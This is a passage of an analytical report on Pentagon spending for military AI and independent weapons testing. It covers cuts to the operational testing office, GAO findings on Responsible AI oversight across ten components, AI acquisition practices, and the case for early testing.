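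This suggests the Pentagon is changing the kind of testing it pays for, rather than simply defunding tests. DOT&E's account made up 21% of this money in FY2025 and 10% in FY2026, and would make up 2% in FY2027. Nearly all the growth goes to equipment, ranges and methods, while the money for independent judgement shrinks.

For the Army's drone, central test investment might buy better jammers and cameras that record where each decoy stood, which would make any trial more informative. That money would not pay for the official who insists on a trial with tired soldiers and a hostile opposing unit, or who tells Congress when the Army skipped it. An armed force needs both the equipment and the official, because neither can make up for the lack of the other.

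The new equipment may not be mainly for AI either. The House's spending bill has more than $7.5 billion for hypersonic weapons and test infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, need costly wind tunnels and long flight ranges. A large part of the increase for test technology may pay for these, though the R-1 does not divide the line by type of weapon.

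### The CDAO's lines

The CDAO handles both AI adoption and responsible AI, but its budget makes spending on the two difficult to compare. A small line called "CDAO Activities", which included Responsible AI work, had $8.9 million in FY2025 and nothing afterwards. Over the same period, Alpha-1, the office's line for AI development, grew from $48.5 million to $645.9 million, and the FY2027 request is $1.47 billion.

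The public can no longer see a separate sum for Responsible AI, but other budget lines make it doubtful that the Pentagon dropped the work and put the money into development. The CDAO's much larger demonstration line fell from $330.3 million to $14.1 million in the same year, and the office plainly did not stop building software. Much of that work may have moved to a new enterprise software line, which opened that year with $387.2 million. The Responsible AI work could have moved in the same way, perhaps into Alpha-1 itself.

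The share of Alpha-1 that goes to assurance is therefore important, but the R-1 gives only one figure for the whole line. Assurance would need just 0.6% of Alpha-1's $1.47 billion request for FY2027 to match the old line's $8.9 million. To keep up with growth, it would need about $35 million, or 2.4% of the request, which is the old line's size relative to the combined funding for Alpha-1 and the demonstration line in FY2025. Either amount would be hard to detect in the total.

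The department's description of related spending gives little assurance that testing will be funded. Of Alpha-1's request, $500 million is mandatory, the same sum that the overview allots to the "Pace Setting Projects" of Hegseth's January strategy. Those projects are supposed to build up the foundations of military AI, which the overview lists as infrastructure, data, models, policies and talent. The list does not include testing, and although an official might say that it comes under models or policies, the wording would not stop a manager from leaving it out.

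Three of the Army's early research lines had AI in their names, one each for basic research, applied research and advanced technology. Together they had $52.0 million in FY2025 and $68.2 million in FY2026, and the department requested nothing for them in FY2027. Explainability methods usually come from research at this stage. The Army may have stopped the work, which would be a serious loss, or it may have spread it among lines for drones, radios and armoured vehicles on the reasoning that every weapon now uses AI. Spreading the work out might bring researchers closer to the systems they study, but it would leave outsiders unable to count what they spend.

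### Computing and contracts

The largest AI item in the request is the $46.0 billion of mandatory money that the overview lists for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which is outside RDT&E. It would pay mainly for computing that the government would own, including a central backbone, regional computing centres inside and outside the United States, and containers of computers for use near the front. The department argues that buying scattered clusters of processors one at a time is inefficient and too expensive to continue. The item is about 409 times the FY2027 request for DOT&E.

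A smaller figure for the AI computing request, $29.5 billion, also circulates. The overview's description of the $46.0 billion has no breakdown that would explain the difference, so the total in the department's own table is safer to use. Some of the computers could also run safety tests, since large-scale simulation and red-teaming need a lot of computing power. But the description lists only training, operations and shared infrastructure, and using the computers for assurance would also require staff and time.

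Contracts are another sign that deployment is growing fast. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System from $480 million to almost $1.3 billion. Two months later it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A ceiling is the most the government may pay over several years, and the payments come out of budget lines like those above. Adding contracts to budget requests would therefore count some of the same dollars twice.

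### Why no official total exists

The Pentagon publishes no figure for what it spends on AI safeguards, and outsiders can't work one out from the R-1, mainly because programmes pay for most of their own tests. The Missile Defense Agency is an exception because it has separate budget lines for testing. The biggest, Ballistic Missile Defense Test, has a FY2027 request of $1.07 billion, more than nine times the request for DOT&E's entire account. If testing one family of weapons costs that much, the testing funded within all the other programmes must cost far more than the separate testing accounts show. Total spending on testing could therefore rise even if DOT&E's budget were cut.

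Classified programmes make up $58.7 billion, or 17%, of the FY2027 RDT&E request, and the R-1 gives only their totals. If 1% of that went to testing, it would be $587 million, five times DOT&E's request. The overview also lists $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and says the details are available at a higher classification. There may be good military reasons for this secrecy, but the most sensitive systems are also ones where a failure could do great harm.

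The accounts that do name testing cover far more than AI. The 268 weapons systems under DOT&E's oversight include ships and missiles with little machine learning. An equal split of the office's account would give each system about $1.25 million in FY2026 and $420,000 in FY2027. The real distribution is surely very uneven, and an AI system might get much more than the average or nothing. So even the 0.03% share measures independent oversight of every kind of weapon, not AI safeguards alone.

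The Pentagon's spending codes can be a misleading measure of test spending. Code 6.6 covers test ranges among other things, and in the accounts that serve the whole department, it would rise by $1.4 billion in FY2027. But a single line for joint command and control, the networks that pass information and orders among the armed services, would rise by $1.5 billion. Combined spending on everything else under the code, including testing, would fall slightly.

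The R-1 also leaves out money outside RDT&E, such as the operations and maintenance funds that probably pay for monitoring. The salaries of many oversight staff also come from other funds. Some deployment spending is missing too, as the $46.0 billion for computing shows, so both sides of the comparison are incomplete.

The figures can still show a change in direction where a budget line keeps its name and purpose from one year to the next. DOT&E's account shows one clearly, even after allowing for the transfers. But the figures cannot support a statement such as "the Pentagon spends 21 cents on safety for every $100 of AI", because the 21 cents covers one office, which checks all weapons, and the $100 includes shipping containers.

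### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress had not enacted the spending bill or the defence authorisation act for FY2027 by early December, so every FY2027 figure above was still a request. The committees had, however, already given their views on parts of the request.

A June draft of the House's spending bill gives DOT&E's account $127.4 million, $15 million more than the department requested (House Appropriations Committee, 2026). This would reverse only 7% of the cut. The account would make up 0.06% of the bill's RDT&E funding, compared with 0.23% of the discretionary RDT&E funding Congress enacted for FY2026. The committee approved its bill 34 to 27, along party lines, with $1 billion for DAWG. This matches the department's discretionary request and is more than four times DAWG's FY2026 funding. MeriTalk reports that the committee called the plan to fund major purchases through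 reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated".

Senate appropriators went further in November. Their bill moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into discretionary funding and adds $3 billion for DAWG, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If that comes on top of the requested $1 billion, DAWG would have $4 billion. This is a small fraction of $54.6 billion, but it would be more dependable because Congress could renew it each year. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the split request leaves the budget process "disjointed". It adds that the department had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. If officials could not commit that money quickly, they might also have struggled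 to commit a DAWG budget 242 times the previous year's.

The authorisation act was also unfinished. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to authorise the President's discretionary request. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, regional test hubs and special corridors for testing small drones. Another section would start a pilot programme on technology for proving that a human authorised an important action. The bill therefore addresses safeguards, but it cannot fund them.

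Congress had extended government funding to 11 December with a stopgap, largely at FY2026 levels. By 24 November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin. The White House then sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted in a further stopgap lasting until 31 March, as Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so they may have a large say in the final amounts.

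During the delay, a stopgap at the FY2026 rate would give DOT&E about $168 million between 1 October and 31 March, more than the department requested for the entire year. DAWG had no discretionary money in FY2026, and the Senate committee notes that stopgaps do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation. Unless Congress makes an exception, DAWG would have only what remains of its earlier money. For a few months, the stopgap therefore protects DOT&E's funding while holding back a programme that DOT&E might have to oversee. This results from budget law, and nobody in Congress appears to have planned it.

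The mandatory money looks unlikely to arrive. Russell Vought, the President's budget director, acknowledged in early December that a large reconciliation bill for defence had probably reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. The White House was looking for other ways to raise the money. Emil Michael had already said that without the reconciliation funds the Pentagon might have to make trade-offs, possibly favouring cheap autonomous weapons over more elaborate ones. "We just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast," he said, in Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. DAWG could end up with more than $1 billion even if reconciliation fails, at the expense of other weapons.

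The proposed cut to DOT&E is in the discretionary request, so Congress could approve it in an ordinary spending bill whether or not the $53.6 billion for drones is provided.

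## What auditors found at the independent weapons-testing office

DOT&E had already lost most of its staff when the Pentagon proposed to shrink the office's budget for FY2027. Hegseth ordered the staff cuts on 27 May 2025 in a two-page memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons deliveries to troops.

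Under the memo, the office had to drop such work at once and keep 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones. Everyone else would receive a layoff notice within seven days, and the senior executives who ran the office went on leave immediately. The Pentagon also had seven days to end all contractor support, though after 60 days the office could ask the Deputy Secretary to restore some of it. Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, took over as acting director.

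Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Salaries would account for little of that, since cutting even 100 posts at $250,000 each would save only $25 million. Contractors cost more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), the office used between 100 and 200 of them, many from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre. But most of the saving would have to come from ending or moving the test programmes that DOT&E manages itself. Critics often mention a budget cut of nearly 80%, which is roughly what Hegseth projected, but Congress cut the account by only about 4% in FY2026.

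### Counting the staff

A Senate report accompanying the FY2026 defence authorisation bill included a provision for GAO to examine the reorganisation. Between January and June 2026, the auditors compared staffing data from before and after the memo, read documents from DOT&E and IDA, and interviewed officials at DOT&E, in the Deputy Secretary's office and in the Pentagon's personnel service. They judged the data reliable enough to use, and the Pentagon gave only technical comments on their draft.

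GAO lists the office's authorised civilian posts by area, and the bottom row here adds them up:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
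| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first total does not match press accounts of the same audit. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports another count from a defence official, of 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

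Vacancies explain some of these differences, because an office can have more posts than people. They can't explain why one count has 89 posts and another 126, since both refer to authorised posts. The reorganisation abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and no row in the table clearly matches it. Some of the 37 posts missing from the lower count may have been in that directorate, but this is a guess. The cut to 30 posts was 66% by the lower figure and 76% by the higher one. By January 2026 the office had 45 posts, which was still 49% below the lower figure and 64% below the higher one.

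The recovery has been uneven. Cyber assessment is nearly back to its old size, and the space team has tripled from its low point, but the land team has only 5 of its 19 posts. The land team would probably handle an Army drone with a recognition program, and the emerging technologies directorate that might have advised the team no longer exists. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) notes that testing AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analytics. The office plans to study how the Pentagon's recent cuts to testing staff have affected that expertise.

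### A shorter list of weapons

DOT&E's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from FY2021 to FY2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in FY2025, a drop of 35%. Kane and Chaudhry's figure of 268 weapons is therefore out of date. An equal split of the FY2027 request among the 173 programmes would give each about $650,000, not $420,000.

The Pentagon handled the change badly. On 5 August 2025 it sent Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, a list of 251 programmes. Two days later DOT&E posted a new list, dated 31 July, that omitted 94 of them. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross suspected that the first answer was deliberately inaccurate, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). But DOT&E had just lost most of its staff and may have sent an old list by mistake.

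The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted 99 removals, which would leave 152 programmes. DOT&E's count of 173 at the end of September includes programmes under operational-test oversight, live-fire oversight or both. The office had also merged some entries and stopped overseeing some weapons' operational tests while still overseeing their live-fire tests. Different counting rules may therefore explain much of the gap.

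GAO found that some programmes were removed because they had finished testing, others because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and some because DOT&E had decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The first three reasons are harmless, but the last is harder to judge, because an office with a third of its former posts has a strong reason to find oversight unnecessary. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) lists missile-tracking satellites and the Army's new assault aircraft among the removed programmes. The aircraft was still in development, and the Army wanted to speed it up. Warren's office values the removed programmes at $74.5 billion or more.

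Even with the shorter list, each person had more work. In May 2025 the air, naval, space and land teams had 62 posts for about 250 programmes, or about four per post. In June they had 17 posts for much the same list, or about 15 per post. By January 2026 they had 28 posts for 173 programmes, or about six per post. These averages are rough because some posts were vacant and some belonged to managers, but they suggest that the workload in January 2026 was about 50% higher than before the cut.

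### What the heavier workload can and cannot prove

DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. One gap in expertise was in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Suppose the Army submits a plan for its drone's operational test in which the opposing unit jams the radio link with outdated equipment. An officer who knows electronic warfare would notice and send the plan back. An officer who normally follows armoured vehicles might approve it, and the drone could then pass without facing the kind of jamming an enemy would use.

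Other parts of the order hampered the remaining staff. IDA manages the Pentagon's raw test data, so when its contract stopped, action officers had trouble accessing the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified programmes. The office's deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in standing to a two-star general (Military Times, 2026). Lower-ranking action officers took on those roles alongside their own work, and a general who dislikes a test plan may find it easier to ignore them.

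An audit like this is good evidence about an office's capacity because staffing records show how many posts were lost, and the people doing the work know best which skills are missing. Action officers would benefit from a bigger office, but the records support what they told GAO about their workload.

GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not confirm that this had happened with any weapon fielded since May 2025. To find a case, auditors would have to compare similar weapons fielded before and after the cuts, using later tests or combat records. This would be difficult because the original test records would not include undocumented shortfalls. It is also early for such a comparison, because weapons take years to reach troops and many of those arriving now went through their main tests before the memo.

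DOT&E's output is only a partial check, though it appears to support Hegseth. The office approved 87 test plans in FY2025, up from 65 the year before, while its reports fell only from 47 to 43, according to its annual report and its *Executive Summary* for FY2024. But FY2025 began in October 2024, so the office had its full staff for eight of the twelve months. The number of approved plans is also a poor measure of how carefully anyone read them.

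The test results are no more conclusive. DOT&E judged 4 of 11 weapons (36%) operationally effective in FY2025, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few weapons, chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in five. Much of the testing must also have taken place before the cut. The office's capacity still matters, because nearly half of the weapons it assessed over those nine years fell short of full effectiveness.

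### The middle tier of acquisition

The action officers also worried that some weapons might never come before them. They told GAO that the armed services could avoid operational and live-fire testing by using the middle tier of acquisition, a route for rapid prototyping and fielding that lets a programme skip some of the usual steps for buying weapons.

DOT&E's legal duty covers major programmes. A programme is major if its cost passes a set threshold or if the director or the Secretary of Defense designates it as major, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) gives the thresholds as $525 million for research and development, in 2020 dollars, or $3 billion for procurement. The office does not have to oversee middle-tier programmes, but the director can choose to. Congress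 gave DOT&E $10.6 million in FY2024 to oversee more of them, yet in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list.

The services' own agencies may test the other 95 or so, and some may still be too early in development for a field trial, but they have no outsider who can reject a weak test plan and report to Congress. The services' rules don't fully make up for this. GAO's December 2025 review of testing policy found that the rules for the middle tier largely omit good practices such as involving testers early. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of that review's 13 recommendations. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

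These programmes can also be large. In an earlier review, GAO examined 15 of them, which the Pentagon expected to cost more than $12 billion in total, an average of more than $800 million each.

GAO's concern is about weapons in general, so applying it to AI takes some inference. The middle tier is built for prototypes, so it suits a recognition program that its makers update every few months, and managers already face pressure to deliver quickly. A manager could choose it for those reasons without wanting to avoid testing, and the drone would still miss independent oversight.

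Cheap drones may also escape oversight on the ordinary route. If the Army bought 10,000 drones at $20,000 each, it would spend $200 million, far below the procurement threshold. Development costs would probably fall below their threshold too. The statutory limit on the Barrier Removal Board's waivers does not apply to drones that the statute does not cover. DOT&E could still add the drone to its list, since its criteria include weapons that provide a critical capability and programmes of high interest to Congress or the department. That decision rests with the director, who already has too few staff for the programmes on the list.

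GAO made no formal recommendations but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes and whether the director has enough authority over the office's staffing.

### The case for a smaller office

The Pentagon argued in 2025 that the cut removed duplication, returned DOT&E to the oversight role Congress intended and put more trust in the armed services. Hegseth said in a video that troops would get what they need faster, DefenseScoop reported. That November, he said at the National War College that the department meant to take more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations.

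Some of this is reasonable, because DOT&E had taken on many tasks beyond approving plans and writing reports. Frank Kendall, Air Force Secretary under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had expanded over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense", though he considered its work valuable as well as burdensome. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021 and a fierce critic of the cut, acknowledged that the office performed many "unstated functions", such as seeking out new testing technology, but said the services lack the staff to do this themselves.

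GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. Contractors, developers and operational testers often repeat one another's tests, and DOT&E wants to combine them. The Army saves time and loses little if one flight of its drone can serve both the engineers and the operational testers, provided that soldiers fly it under realistic conditions.

The Pentagon's case is weakest on evidence. Warren asked for the internal review behind the memo and the calculation of the $300 million saving, but the department supplied neither. It did confirm that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, took part in the review. The omission fits a wider pattern. According to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026), the Pentagon shed more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025 without consistently doing the legally required analysis of the effects.

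The department has also not shown that DOT&E was delaying weapons. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* recounts an older GAO audit that found no significant dispute between the office and the programme in 90% of cases. This doesn't rule out delays, since a programme can lose months to a test without disputing it, but it suggests that the office was not in constant conflict with the people who build weapons.

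### Former officials and Congress reply

Zacharias predicted that the smaller office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under Biden, argued that the services' test agencies may lack the clout to get faults fixed, whereas a service knows that DOT&E will report a poor test to Congress. He also said that specialists in testing complex systems are hard to replace, and that AI will increase the need for them.

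Shortly before the memo, DOT&E had put Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, on its oversight list. Several unnamed sources told Albon that this prompted the memo, describing it as the final provocation after years of friction with the services. Zacharias also suspected that the Pentagon wanted to field the shield quickly. The Pentagon gives a different reason, and anonymous sources are weak evidence of a motive, especially when some may have been about to lose their jobs. Still, the timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the Golden Dome decision led to the memo.

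The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will cost far more than the cut saves. The Army's augmented-reality headset cost $1.5 billion, equal to five years of the projected saving. If the full office prevented one such loss every five years, it would pay for itself. However, DOT&E was fully staffed throughout the headset's troubles, so independent testers don't always prevent a loss.

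Members of Congress from both parties objected. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision "reckless and damaging". The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee wrote that it was concerned and asked Hegseth to explain (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). The committee saw a growing need for independent testing, particularly of cyber and electromagnetic systems.

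Congress then required, in the FY2026 authorisation act, that each Pentagon budget request include enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The next request cut the account by two-thirds. Congress also wanted a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due within 60 days of the FY2026 spending law. The office had not delivered it by May 2026.

In August, Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth 26 more questions. The last was about DOT&E's annual reports, which the office had removed from its public web pages at the end of July. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, since a language model can read 25 years of reports in minutes. But the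 law requires an unclassified version that anyone may read, and removing the reports did little to keep them secret. In mid-August, POGO found that the files were still online for anyone who knew their addresses, and it published copies.

The FY2026 report will be the first to cover a full year under the smaller staff. Unless the Pentagon reverses the restriction, readers will need a Pentagon access card to open the report on the office's website.

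## What reviews of AI programmes found

The shortage of independent testers would matter less if the people who build and buy military AI checked it well themselves. Congress's auditors at the GAO spent two years examining whether they do. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers one use of AI in each of ten parts of the Pentagon.

Bot Mutiny's blog post about the audit, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Their uses of AI included automatic target recognition, which the Army's drone would perform, and "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps towards a goal by itself.

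The auditors sent out a questionnaire, and the components answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025. These are the main results:

| What the component reported about its AI use | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after fielding | 7 |
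| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the outputs | 3 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had not identified such risks | 4 |
| Had no requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The four components that had identified no risks are more worrying than the six that had, because the tenets ask programmes to look for risks. Any system that picks out targets can go wrong in conditions its builders did not test, so a component that has found no risks has probably not looked very hard. It may also be too soon to look, since Czyz, the review's director, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage.

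The answer about requirements matters because testers measure a system against them. If the Army requires only that the drone recognise armoured vehicles, the developmental testers have no reason to check whether a soldier can switch the program off when it malfunctions. Some of the four systems may still have had sensible reliability requirements, even if nobody wrote them with the tenets in mind, but a programme that leaves such requirements to chance will get some of them wrong.

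Monitoring is probably the weakest of the safeguards in the survey. Three officials did not know whether it would happen, so they had probably not budgeted for it. The seven who expected monitoring were predicting a future budget, which somebody else may control.

### How far ten answers go

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher. GAO's survey of ten therefore covered fewer than 3% of them. GAO did not choose the ten at random, and it warned against applying the results to the whole department. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a department-wide share of such answers anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

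The components also supplied these answers themselves. Officials have reasons to describe their projects favourably, so when they tell an auditor that they don't know whether their system will be monitored, that admission deserves more trust than their assurances.

The survey closed five months before Hegseth's AI strategy, which set a 30-day target for new models, so it provides limited evidence about the Pentagon's present leaders. It can't show whether the strategy has made the checking worse.

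Two of the written answers are more useful than the counts because they name particular obstacles. The Marine Corps said that the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where one would expect the most sensitive systems to run. The Air Force said that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The Air Force has every reason to get on with its suppliers, yet its answer supports the Brennan Center's complaint that vendors keep control of what government testers need to see.

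### Three people and a council

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is the office meant to help with such problems. CDAO officials told GAO that the division's task was to speed up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to ease policy barriers.

A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for this work, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three. The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI leaves the work itself to the components and has the CDAO write guidance and provide tools, so in practice those three people would not examine every AI use in the department. If they did, each would have 126 to examine, compared with 38 if all ten posts were filled. The small staff still limits how much the division can fix when tools don't work on classified networks.

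The 2022 plan set out 64 "lines of effort". In April 2026, 29 of them (45%) were unfinished, according to Military Times. The count gives every effort equal weight, though some are much easier than others. One of the first that the department finished required each component to name or hire a lead for Responsible AI, which a component can do by adding a title to someone's existing job. The 35 finished efforts may therefore amount to less than 55% of the work. But some of the other 29 may no longer be worth finishing after four years of change in the technology.

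The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to share information, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a contribution to government-wide work on AI risk. Both are safeguards too, so a very small staff had to drop one piece of safety work to do another.

The gap also began before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so Hegseth's preference for speed cannot have started it, and the present leadership cannot have caused the whole decline.

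Officials from four components told the auditors about problems that a working council could have eased during the gap. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, had trouble coordinating its part of the 2022 plan. The Air Force was building its own AI governance system and struggled to find out what other components had done. ExecutiveGov mentions uneven readings of the department's guidance as another problem the council exists to resolve. These problems amount to delays and duplicated work, which are much less harmful than a faulty weapon, but two services that read the same guidance differently may also test the same kind of drone differently.

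The council is meeting again but has no charter that sets out responsibilities or how often it must meet. GAO recommended that the CDAO write one and address the division's staffing needs.

### After the recommendations

The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations in an email. A GAO representative confirmed to NPR, in the article on KJZZ's site, that it had carried out neither by 22 October, though that proves little only eight days after publication. Two days later EconoTimes found both still listed as open, with no completion date. Although the department agreed to address the staff shortage, CDAO officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was being restructured.

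The most visible change since then came on 13 November, when the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. This followed a September executive order that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes will continue. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, the Marine Corps told staff in a message about the new terms that the rules on responsible use stay the same.

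The office also removed most of its staff from its website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the leadership page now lists only Cameron Stanley and Stanley's deputy, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were empty, but one such source is weak evidence, and any vacancies could be due to a routine reorganisation. Outsiders who want to know whether the Responsible AI Division has hired anyone will probably have to wait for the auditors' next update.

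The Pentagon's record with earlier AI recommendations is mixed. In 2022 GAO recommended changes to the department's AI strategy. It considers one of those recommendations met, because the department included the principles of GAO's AI accountability framework in its 2023 strategy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. It recommended that the department assign responsibility and set a timeline for identifying that workforce, and this recommendation was still open in May 2026.

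### How agencies buy AI

An official who wants to test a system may find that the contract doesn't allow it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases: four at the Pentagon, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible for them.

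The auditors chose the 13 to cover different kinds of AI, types of contract and stages of development. The Pentagon's four came from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Such a sample can show what kinds of problem exist but not how common each one is. The auditors also grouped the problems that most of the agencies mentioned, so they could have left out a problem specific to weapons.

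The review describes choices agencies face when they buy AI, several of which affect testing. Some agencies decided what they needed and awarded a contract for it, while others were offered a product when they had no specific AI requirement. If a firm offers the Army a finished recognition program for its drones before the Army has specified how many tractors the program may mistake for tanks, the Army has no standard to test it against, and the firm's own demonstration can easily become the standard.

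Agencies buy AI either as a product, such as a piece of software, or as a service, in which the vendor continually supplies the model's outputs. A service saves the agency from running the model itself, but government testers may never hold a fixed copy, and the version they tested in March may not be the one soldiers are using in June. The Army would need contract terms that give it notice of each update and a chance to repeat its tests.

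Vague requirements also make pricing harder. Federal rules allow a fixed price when the requirements are definite enough to show what would be fair. Otherwise, an agency may have to pay the contractor's costs, which rise with each additional round of testing. This gives a programme manager who is short of money a reason to cut testing. Under a fixed price, the contractor pays for the additional testing and has the same reason to cut it.

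The auditors' main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned through a common online collection. Officials at all four said they were not prepared to do so, because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect lessons. They could have shared contract terms on testing and data rights, among other things. If the Navy discovers too late that it has no right to test a vendor's model on Navy pictures, and doesn't share that lesson, the Army may sign the same contract a year later.

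All four agencies agreed to change their policies. The changes would cost very little compared with the AI they are buying, and may be the cheapest improvement any of these reviews proposes. But they would help only if officials were frank about the lessons, and an official who writes down a mistake for the whole government to read takes a small career risk.

### Whether early testing speeds delivery

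Hegseth's strategy treats testing as a cause of delays. Officials in weapons programmes often tell auditors the same thing, blaming late delivery on problems found in testing. In its December 2025 review of testing policy, GAO argues that testing reveals the problems behind these delays rather than causing them. Programmes often begin with unrealistic plans, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests. When the tests show that the weapon doesn't work as planned, the schedule slips.

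If that is right, cancelling the test would save time only by letting the fault reach the troops. But GAO also concedes that traditional testing, which comes late and reacts to a finished design, does little to speed development. Hegseth and the auditors agree that the present system is too slow. The auditors want testing to start earlier, while Hegseth called in a November 2025 memo for less test oversight, simpler requirements and better test infrastructure.

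The auditors took their standard from earlier research on companies that release complicated products quickly. Those companies involve testers when they first plan a product. They test in repeated cycles, build the simplest version that customers would find useful, and keep asking users for feedback as they improve it. They also use "digital twins", computer models of a physical product that engineers can test before the product exists.

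For the drone, a tester at the first planning meeting would ask how far away the vehicle will be and what the light will be like. The engineers could then run each new version of the recognition program through thousands of simulated scenes overnight, and give a rough version to a platoon within months. Soldiers might report at once that the box on the screen hides the vehicle. In a traditional programme, they might not report this until the operational test, after the Army had ordered the screens.

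Whether early testing saves time depends on how often serious faults occur. Suppose an early test always adds one month and catches 80% of faults, and that a fault takes one month to fix if found early and six months if found late.

| Chance of a serious fault | Expected delay without early test (months) | Expected delay with early test (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
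| 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With these invented numbers, early testing speeds up delivery on average whenever the chance of a serious fault is above one in four. DOT&E found that nearly half the weapons it assessed over nine years were not fully effective, so the real chance may well be higher than that. But early testing probably would have missed some of those shortfalls. For a simple program that a firm has already sold to thousands of customers, the chance may be much lower, in which case the extra month would be wasted.

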